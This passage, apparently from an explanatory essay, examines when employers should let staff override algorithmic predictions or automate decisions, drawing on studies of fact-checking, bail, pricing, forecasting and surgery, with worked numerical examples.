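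When the employer can take the decision back, a better-informed employee never leaves her worse off, because she can ignore him and act on the prediction. If she must always delegate, she loses that protection. Xu proves that for some predictions, mandatory delegation is strictly worse than acting on the algorithm, unless she and the employee have identical thresholds or his private information can settle the matter completely.

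The employer may also be able to choose what the algorithm reveals. Xu finds that the most accurate prediction isn't always the best one to show an employee whose aims differ from the employer's. Sometimes it's better to give full information about one outcome and less about the other, or to provide no algorithm. Xu acknowledges that users might detect such a design and stop trusting the predictions, which seems a serious drawback for a tool that staff use every day.

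The second and third premises are the hardest to meet in practice. A bank may suspect that its managers are too cautious without knowing whether they want a 70% or a 90% chance of repayment. It may also be unable to tell whether a manager's decision reflects caution or private information. Xu leaves the problem of separately estimating employees' aims and information to future work.

### Automating the confident cases

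An employer can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring how well people decide, without finding out why they err. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky take this approach in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026). They show people an AI's probability $x$ that a statement is true and measure the share of correct classifications, $V(x)$.

The probabilities are calibrated, so 70% of the statements that the AI rates at 70% are true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The employer should therefore let people decide when

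$$V(x) > \max(x, 1-x),$$

and automate the decision otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues call $V$ a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, the employer can find the best policy from $V$ and the AI's probabilities without a theory of why people make mistakes. It captures the effects of overconfidence, laziness and useful knowledge all at once.

They estimated $V$ in an online fact-checking experiment in which 1,501 participants each assessed 30 statements based on Wikipedia. The participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access.

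When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than chance. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by copying it. The best policy was therefore to automate those cases and give people the rest, along with the AI's probability.

A second experiment, with new participants, tested that policy against others:

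| Who decides | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI helped more than having them work together on each one. In the cases where the AI wasn't confident, showing people its probability made no significant difference, since a probability near 50% gives them little information. Predictions based on the first experiment were within half a percentage point of the selective policies' actual accuracy, which is good evidence that the method works, at least for this task.

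A perfect reasoner would never do worse by seeing the AI's probability before deciding, so automation helps here only because people combine information badly. Agarwal and colleagues find that the main cause is overconfidence. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would add only 0.1. Telling these participants to trust the AI more would therefore do little to improve their accuracy. The radiologists in the earlier experiment, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas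 amateurs may overrate their abilities but trust advice. This is only a guess, since it rests on one experiment with each group.

The August 2026 version also estimates the effect of using a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. With this model, the best policy would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and the gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Out of 1,000 statements, people would check 139 to get about four more right. At the experiment's average of 47 seconds a statement, each extra correct answer would take about 27 minutes of work.

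This estimate assumes people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one. It also covers only statements that anyone can look up. A model with web access can find much of what the participants found, but it couldn't find private information, such as a letter on a manager's desk.

### When the exception falls in a confident case

Automating the confident cases would have removed the observer who saw Professor Glotz's broken leg. The table gave its prediction for his evening a 90% probability, so under that policy nobody would have reviewed it. Private information is often most valuable in such cases, because a confident prediction has the largest error when it is wrong.

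$V(x)$ averages over every case with the same prediction, so it can favour automation even when staff have valuable information about some of those cases. Take 1,000 loan applicants, each with a predicted 90% chance of repaying. Twenty of them have just lost their jobs, which isn't in the model's data, and all twenty will default. Lending to everyone is the right decision for 900 applicants. If staff decide freely, they may be right about all twenty and about 80% of the others, for a total of 804, so the average favours automation.

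A narrower exception would do better than either. If staff could refuse a loan only after confirming that the applicant had lost a job, they would be right 920 times. Agarwal and colleagues note that an employer can estimate $V$ separately for different kinds of case. A bank could therefore estimate one curve for applications with a confirmed new fact and another for the rest.

Xu's condition leads to the same exception by different reasoning. Suppose the bank's thresholds are still 60% and 75%, and the model gives an applicant a 95% chance. About one time in 91, the manager learns something that lowers the chance to 5%. Otherwise it rises slightly, to 96%. Both thresholds lie between 5% and 96%, so the bank should delegate despite the model's confidence, because the choice depends on how far the manager's information can move the probability. The policies differ because Xu assumes that the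 manager reasons correctly in the other 90 cases, whereas people in the fact-checking experiment did not.

That experiment contained little broken-leg information. Agarwal and colleagues checked by building a classifier that combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities as well as possible. It was right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the selective policy's 74.9%. In the cases the policy automated, people's answers added almost nothing to the AI's. An employer could run the same check on its own records before removing people from cases where the AI is confident, although facts as rare as the lost jobs might not show up in a small sample.

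Keeping an exception open also means somebody has to check for it. Reading 1,000 applications at two minutes each costs £600 at £18 an hour, while avoiding twenty defaults saves £1,200, so the bank gains £600. If it avoided only five defaults, it would lose £300. People may also look less carefully where they expect to find nothing. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it even odds.

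### Saving an override for a better case

A limit on overrides is attractive because the employer doesn't have to judge any individual case. It worked for the Chinese vending machines, but the workers there could compare all the products in a machine before choosing. A manager with two overrides a month has to decide whether to use one without knowing what cases will come up later.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should ration overrides over time. The person has $K$ overrides to use over $T$ periods, and in each period she sees how much an override would gain. Using one now means that she can't use it later. If $V(\tau,k)$ is the most she can expect to achieve with $\tau$ periods and $k$ overrides left, she should override only when the gain is at least

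$$V(\tau-1,k) - V(\tau-1,k-1),$$

which is the value of carrying that override into the next period.

Suppose a manager has one override left. An override would gain nothing in half of all weeks and £10, £40 or £70, with equal chances, in the other half. With one week left, she should use it for any gain. With two weeks left, she should use it only for a gain of more than £20, because saving it for the last week would gain £20 on average. The threshold rises to about £32 with three weeks left, £39 with four and £45 with five. A £40 override is therefore worth making with four weeks left but not with five, even though it improves on the recommendation in both cases.

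Under a limit, the cost of deviating therefore includes the better override she may have to give up later.

The best pace depends on how uneven the gains are. If every useful override gains £40, the manager with two weeks left should use hers at the first opportunity. But suppose 95% of useful overrides gain £10 and the other 5% gain £610. The average is still £40 and the threshold is still £20, but she should now let nearly every opportunity pass and wait for one of the rare £610 gains. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gains by the same number doesn't change how often she should override.

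Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. They count a decision as an override if it departs from a rule they inferred from the data. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently left it, which fits the idea that an override has less of a downside when places are free. Override rates were also highest on Mondays and early in the financial year. The model predicts more overrides early on when the gains from them are fairly even, but staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern, so the researchers treat these findings as descriptive.

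The model also assumes that the person knows exactly what each override would gain. Someone as overconfident as the fact-checkers might use the whole allowance on bad overrides. With a fixed deadline, the threshold falls to zero in the last period, so if staff can't carry unused overrides forward, an employer should expect some of the weakest overrides at the end of the month.

In the homelessness model, the default gives a place to the most vulnerable household. An override gives it to a household that would benefit more, and "gain" means that extra benefit. If the service chose to put need first, the caseworker's override replaces that aim with another one. Limiting how often she can do this doesn't settle whether she should do it at all.

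### Blame for departing from a recommendation

Employees who are formally free to override an algorithm may still have a reason to avoid doing so. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, discusses a model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which a recommendation can change people's preferences as well as their beliefs. In their model, the recommended action becomes a default, and people feel worse about a mistake if they departed from that default.

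Suppose a judge weighs the harm of needlessly detaining someone at 40 and the harm of releasing someone who then offends at 60. She should detain when the risk is above 40/(40 + 60), or 40%. If a tool recommends detention and ignoring it would add 40 to the weight she gives a wrong release, her threshold drops to 40/140, or about 29%. She may then detain a defendant even after private information lowers her estimate of his risk to 35%, so the information has no effect on her decision.

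A lenient recommendation works in the other direction. If it halves the blame for a wrong release, her threshold rises to 40/70, or 57%.

Most tools introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, so this effect is usually hard to separate from the information that a recommendation conveys. Kentucky was an exception. Its courts already used a risk score based on a checklist, with 0 to 5 points counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail, but the scoring method stayed the same.

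Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law, including those just below and just above the cutoff of 14 points. Release without money bail became about 50% more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Since judges already knew the risk level, this suggests that the recommendations affected their decisions by more than the information they provided.

Some of that increase may have come from judges being better informed, because the law also required them to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges already considered it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk must have been obvious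 without a score.

The recommendation reflected a policy choice by the legislature. About 90% of cases fell below the cutoff, but judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail before the law. Albright calculates that a recommendation that matched the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

Albright's explanation is that the law reduced the harm judges suffer from lenient mistakes, the only kind the public can see. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as saying that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The study didn't measure blame directly, and some judges may have thought they ought to follow the legislature's advice. Either way, judges changed their decisions without any change in the predictions.

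Pressure can also make people follow a harsh recommendation. Albright mentions that after someone released on low bail killed people, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment. A school therapist described the same worry about letting a student go once a tool had rated them high-risk.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers more systematic evidence. It finds that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants barely changed. The judges were presumably no better at assessing defendants in those weeks, so the election seems to have made overrides riskier for them.

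An employer who punishes employees for overrides that fail, but never for following the algorithm when it turns out to be wrong, also pushes them to follow it. This may prevent some careless overrides, but it also deters cautious employees who have good information. Judging both kinds of failure by what the employee knew at the time would be fairer, though the employer would need a record of that knowledge.

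Another approach is to show fewer recommendations. In McLaughlin and Spiess's current framework, an algorithm can recommend either of two actions or make no recommendation. They tested several designs in an online experiment where each participant made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. The best design was based on the assumption that people would follow advice mainly when they were unsure, so it focused its recommendations on those cases. Participants who received this advice outperformed both unassisted participants and the best algorithm alone. But they had no boss to blame them, so the experiment doesn't test whether such advice relieves pressure to conform.

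### A legal duty to keep a person involved

The law may limit an employer's choice among these rules. Article 14 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, which Xu cites, would have required that high-risk AI systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". In Xu's model, this means the employer must always delegate. By the result about mandatory delegation, the duty would make some decisions worse whenever the employee's aims differ from the employer's.

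That reading is stricter than the quoted words, which concern whether people can oversee a system and don't require a person to decide every case. A bank that automated approvals when its algorithm was confident, but let staff stop or reverse them, might satisfy those words. The adopted Act determines what employers must do and when, so a firm should check its requirements and start dates before automating decisions in a field that the Act treats as high-risk.

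Xu's model leaves out some reasons for such a duty. It measures only the quality of decisions by the employer's standard, while a defendant or a patient may want someone who can hear an objection and answer for the result. But a legal power to override doesn't determine how freely people will use it. Judges in Kentucky could override the recommendation by saying a few words to a court officer, such as "flight risk", and the recommendation still changed their decisions.

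## Passing employees' knowledge to the model

If a supermarket manager cuts her lemonade order because the council is closing the road, the forecasts for bread and milk in her shop will still be too high, and so will the forecasts for the chain's other shop on that road. If she reports the closure instead, the software can recompute every forecast it affects.

Operational constraints can go into the software too. The manager with the small cold store could enter its capacity and the cost of a second delivery once, instead of redoing the calculation each week.

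### When a report is better than an override

A new input is worth adding only if it saves more than it costs. Suppose a chain would pay £5,000 a year to add roadworks to its forecasting software, and each road closure that nobody allows for wastes £40 of stock. With 200 shops and two closures per shop each year, closures could waste £16,000 of stock a year. If managers already prevent half of that waste by overriding the forecast, the new input can save only the other £8,000, which still exceeds its cost. A single shop would save only £40 a year, so the input wouldn't be worth buying at that price.

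A large chain also learns more from its reports than any one manager could. A manager may have seen five closures in her career, while the software would have data on 400 after a year. It could learn that closures reduce lemonade sales more than bread sales, or that shops with their own car parks lose more trade.

However, the report has to arrive in time. If the software runs overnight and the letter comes an hour before the order deadline, she should change the order herself and report the closure afterwards. She may also have to rely on her own judgement when the event is rare. If a film crew hires the car park for a week, for example, the software has no similar events to learn from, even if she describes this one perfectly.

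Some facts are easier for people to use than others. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews laboratory experiments on how people use extra information when forecasting. In one, participants forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach and responded sensibly to how well temperature predicted sales. But in others, people made less use of extra numerical information than they could have, especially when it wasn't linearly related to what they were forecasting. Business students who received rumours about future sales used the correct ones and soon recognised the false ones, although a false rumour made them discount the next one for a while.

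This suggests that the model should use temperature data, while the manager accounts for rumours. In a laboratory, though, a rumour soon proves true or false, whereas a manager may wait months to learn whether a rival shop is closing.

### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

When an event is too rare for the algorithm to learn its effect, the manager can still give her own estimate. The traditional way to collect her judgement is to ask for a complete forecast. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking her instead how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that she has but it does not use. They call her answer the private information adjustment.

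An employee's complete forecast includes her guess about an ordinary week, which the software can already estimate. Suppose the software predicts sales of 120 bottles and she correctly expects a festival to add 60. If she thinks an ordinary week sells 140, she will forecast 200, but if she thinks it sells 105, she will forecast 165. Subtracting the software's 120 leaves 80 in the first case and 45 in the second, with no way to tell how much of either number is due to the festival. If she were asked only how much to adjust the software's prediction, she would answer 60 in both cases.

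Let $a$ be the algorithm's prediction and $v$ the impact of her private information. Let $e_{\text{pub}}$ be her random error in using the public information and $e_{\text{priv}}$ her random error in judging the private information. Then

$$\text{direct forecast} - a = v + e_{\text{pub}} + e_{\text{priv}}, \qquad \text{adjustment} = v + e_{\text{priv}}.$$

The adjustment leaves out $e_{\text{pub}}$. To see how much this helps, suppose the true effects of local events average zero with a standard deviation of 30 bottles, and her errors are independent of these effects and of each other. The software scales down each report by the best factor for its noise. The table shows the typical error remaining in the estimate of $v$. If the software ignored her reports, this error would be 30 bottles.

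| Her random error on public information | Her random error on private information | Error left after a direct forecast | Error left after an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20.9 | 13.4 |
| 0 | 15 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 25 | 30 | 23.8 | 21.2 |

The second row shows that the wording of the question makes no difference if she uses the public information consistently, even if she uses it badly. If she always overestimates hot weeks by 20 bottles, the software can learn to subtract 20 because it also has the temperature. It can't correct a mistake that changes from day to day. In the third row, the adjustment helps less because most of the difficulty is in judging the event itself.

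Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that the gap behaves this way in their models, and controlled experiments with students and online workers supported the predictions. Changing a question on a form is also easy. But the method relies on people being able to separate what they know from what the algorithm has already used. The radiologists who treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own would probably have included some of the shared evidence in an adjustment. Telling staff which features the algorithm uses reduced errors in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, and it should also make the question easier to answer.

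Surgeons often estimate how long their operations will take, so hospitals can test whether experts have anything useful to report. At one academic medical centre that relied mainly on these estimates, *Can statisticians beat surgeons at the planning of operations?* (2013) found that statistical models often predicted durations better than the surgeons did. It added that the surgeons' predictions might still contain valuable information.

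*Is Expert Input Valuable?* (2019) looked for that information in another set of hospital data. It compared models based on physicians' forecasts, recorded data, or both. The combined models did best, so the physicians' forecasts contained something that the data lacked. Simple corrections to the physicians' forecasts performed comparably well. For example, if a surgeon's estimates are usually 15 minutes too short, a scheduler can add 15 minutes. Since the physicians gave complete forecasts, these results don't show whether asking for adjustments would have worked better.

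Expert input doesn't always improve a model. The American College of Surgeons describes a study in which surgeons' intuition before an operation helped predict complications within 30 days, but less accurately than a standard risk calculator. Adding their intuition to the calculator made it no more accurate. Surgeons may have more private information about how long an operation will take than about complications, because the duration depends partly on how they plan to operate.

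Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues had more success predicting hospital readmissions. Their "centaur" model, which used human intuition to improve a machine-learning algorithm, outperformed both the experts and the best algorithm. They project that it could reduce the average readmission rate by 26.4%, but a hospital would have to act effectively on its predictions to achieve this.

### What a record of overrides leaves out

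A firm that never asks its staff for information still has a record of their changes to the algorithm's recommendations. Alibaba's revised packing algorithm used such a record to predict when packers would switch boxes. It is harder to tell from the record whether the changes were right.

Suppose the manager added five cases to her lemonade order in each of 20 weeks last year, eight times because of local events and twelve times because a customer had complained about an empty shelf. If the record contains only the orders, a model trained to imitate her may add about two cases every week, which is her average over the year, or it may link the increases to some recorded feature that happened to coincide with them. If she had chosen a reason from a short menu each time, the chain could have separately compared the event orders and the complaint orders with sales.

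Employees' changes may also be a reaction to the software itself. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, found that managers reacted more strongly to errors from an AI system than to errors from a traditional model with identical performance, making larger adjustments when the AI did badly. A new model trained on those adjustments could treat managers' reactions to the old system's errors as information about demand.

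Even a recorded reason doesn't show what would have happened if the employee had followed the recommendation. This matters more when the employee cuts the order than when she raises it. With 44 bottles in stock and a recommended order of 96, the shop would have had 140 to sell. If the manager orders 156 instead and sells 170 bottles that week, the chain can tell that the shop would have run out with the recommended order. If she cuts the order and sells everything, the till doesn't record the sales she missed, and a model trained on that week could wrongly estimate that her smaller order was about right.

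To fill such gaps, a firm can follow the software in a small random share of the cases where staff would have overridden it, as the car-parts retailer did. Angelova and colleagues relied on the chance assignment of cases to bail judges, but few firms can do that.

In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) used a laboratory experiment and a field study to compare six ways to combine past judgements with a model. In judgmental adjustment, the planner changes the model's forecast. In quantitative correction, the software removes habitual errors from the planner's own forecast. A forecast combination averages the planner's forecast and the model's, and a fourth method uses the planner's judgement as another input to the model.

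Their own method, Human-Guided Learning, repeatedly reweights the planner's judgement and the model's predictions while training the model. It was more accurate than all four of these methods, including judgmental adjustment, the usual form of override. It performed about as well as the sixth method, Integrative Judgment Learning, and sometimes better. How much the planner's knowledge helped therefore depended on how the firm used it. Alur and colleagues likewise use past results to decide where an expert's judgement should count.

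### A model of each salesperson

A model can learn from past decisions even when nobody has recorded the reasons for them. At an American metals retailer, salespeople set a price for each request because the company has thousands of products, cuts metal to order and faces changing metal prices. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, used 139,869 of these decisions to build a separate model of each of the 17 salespeople. Each model predicts the profit margin that the salesperson would charge, given facts such as the order's weight, the metal's cost and how often the client buys.

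The model learns from the prices salespeople set and does not use data on whether clients accepted them, so it copies a salesperson's bad rules along with her good ones. But it applies them the same way every day. A version fitted to all the salespeople explained 67% of the variation in their margins. The remaining third mixes private information, such as a client's remark by phone that the order is urgent, with arbitrary variation, such as charging more in the afternoon to make up for a bad morning.

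To test whether the consistency outweighed the lost information, the company randomly divided 2,075 quotes into two groups over eight business days. Salespeople first entered their own price, then received an email that either showed the price from their own model or only let them confirm or edit their entry. Showing the model's price raised profit by $10.95 per item on the quote, or 11%.

Salespeople moved towards the model's price in only 19.48% of quotes. If the whole gain came from those quotes, the gain on them was roughly $56 an item, compared with an average profit of about $100. That is very large, unless salespeople took the advice mainly on big orders. The estimate may also be too high because it is based on eight days of sales.

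Each client responded to only one price, so Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer had to estimate what would have happened at others. By their estimates, using the models for every quote would earn 4.9% more than the salespeople's own prices, and using another model to choose which quotes to automate would earn 7.8% more. The quotes left to salespeople tended to be the complex ones, such as those with more items or metal that needed processing. According to Columbia Business School's summary of the research, orders from new customers also benefit from human involvement.

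On routine quotes, then, the information the models lost seems to have mattered less than the arbitrary variation they removed. The models could apply a salesperson's usual rules, but they had no access to what a client had told her that morning. A box marked "urgent" on the order form might give them some of that information.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Employees may not want to share their knowledge with a model. Columbia Business School suggests that models of this kind could preserve a firm's knowledge while someone is on parental leave. That would help the firm, but a salesperson may reasonably worry that it will need her less when she returns. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer chose to model individual salespeople partly because replacing them with software was a sensitive matter.

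Employees may also stop gathering information. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reports that, in Lu and Tomlin's (2025) analysis of demand forecasting, giving managers a machine's prediction can reduce the effort they put into forecasting. The firm then has to weigh the benefit of sharing the prediction against the loss of information the managers would have gathered.

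Suppose a manager spends half an hour each Monday calling the council and local event organisers, which costs £9 in wages. What she learns is worth £15 a week to her shop without a forecast but only £7 with one, so she stops calling once she has a forecast. This is sensible if only her shop benefits. But if three other shops could use the same news and would each gain £7, the calls are worth £28 a week to the chain, which loses £19 a week after wages when she stops.

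In Qi and Wang's model, a worker who overrates the AI can do worse than she would without it. She divides limited time among projects, and each succeeds with probability $1-e^{-(\alpha s+t)}$, where $t$ is the time she spends on it and $\alpha s$ is the AI's contribution. Suppose she has 100 hours and each project also takes an hour to set up. Without AI, she does best to spend about 1.15 hours on each project, and about 32 succeed. With an AI contribution of 0.2, she should cut this to 0.85 hours, and about 35 succeed. But if she believes the contribution is 0.6 when it is really 0.2, she spends only 0.18 hours on each project and attempts far more of them, and only about 27 succeed.

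One remedy is to show staff how accurate the system is. Another is to ask for their information before showing them the prediction. The second works well for adjustments based on private information because, in principle, the manager needs to know which facts the forecast includes but doesn't need to see the predicted number.

A manager who does report may have a reason to exaggerate. In *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, Scheele, Thonemann and Slikker (2018) study a firm in which the sales division knows more about demand than the operations division, which places the orders. If sales staff earn commission but don't pay for leftover stock, they may report 150 bottles when they expect 120. If operations learns to deduct a fifth from every report, an honest report of 120 leads to an order for 96.

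The firm could pay sales staff a bonus that falls by 10p for every bottle by which their report is wrong. Inflating a report by 30 bottles would then cost them up to £3, which would deter them only if they gained less than that from the extra stock. The firm should also avoid using the reports to raise sales targets, since that would give staff a reason to report too little.

### Letters, notes and messages

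People once had to turn a fact into a number or a category before a forecasting model could use it. Language models can now do much of that work. *Study: AI improves surgical case length predictions* (OR Manager, 2024) describes research on more than 125,000 planned operations. The researchers used BERT, an early language model, to turn text into numerical inputs for three kinds of prediction model, which significantly improved predictions of how long operations would take. Current language models are far more capable, so they could probably extract more from the same text.

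Better predictions from text don't show how much the surgeons could still add. In the fact-checking study, people had much less to add once a newer model could search the web, but anyone could look up the statements being checked. A retail chain could test for private information in its shops by giving its model the letters and messages that managers receive, still asking the managers for adjustments, and checking whether these continued to improve the forecasts.

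Much of what people call local knowledge is already written down, and some of the rest would be easy to record:

| What the employee knows | Where the information is | How it could reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| A promotion starts on Thursday | The chain's calendar | Connect the calendar to the forecast |
| The council will close the road | A letter | Scan the letter or enter the dates |
| A client needs metal by Friday | A telephone call | Tick a box or transcribe the call |
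| A dozen bottles have faded labels | The shelf | Count them or install a camera |
| A trainee will do part of an operation | The surgeon's plans | Ask the surgeon |
| Green coats look likely to sell | The buyer's impression of the showrooms | Ask for an adjustment and score it later |

A model that reads the council's letter still has to estimate how the closure will affect lemonade sales. A language model may be able to guess reasonably well from the wording and what it has learned about roads and shops, but records of earlier closures would be a better guide. Messages from staff can also contain rumours, or claims made to get more stock.

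Double counting is also harder to avoid when the model reads more text. When the inputs were only past sales and the weather, the manager could be sure that the forecast left out the road closure. If the inputs also include "staff messages", she can't tell whether the forecast of 84 bottles already accounts for her letter. The software could show the main facts behind each forecast and their estimated effects, such as "road closure, minus 36". She would then need to report only what was missing or wrong.

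The faded labels are different because somebody has to look at the shelf before the model can have any data on them. In the time the manager takes to count twelve bottles and type a note, she could add a case to the order. Unless labels fade often enough to justify a camera or a regular count, changing the order is the easier way to use what she saw.
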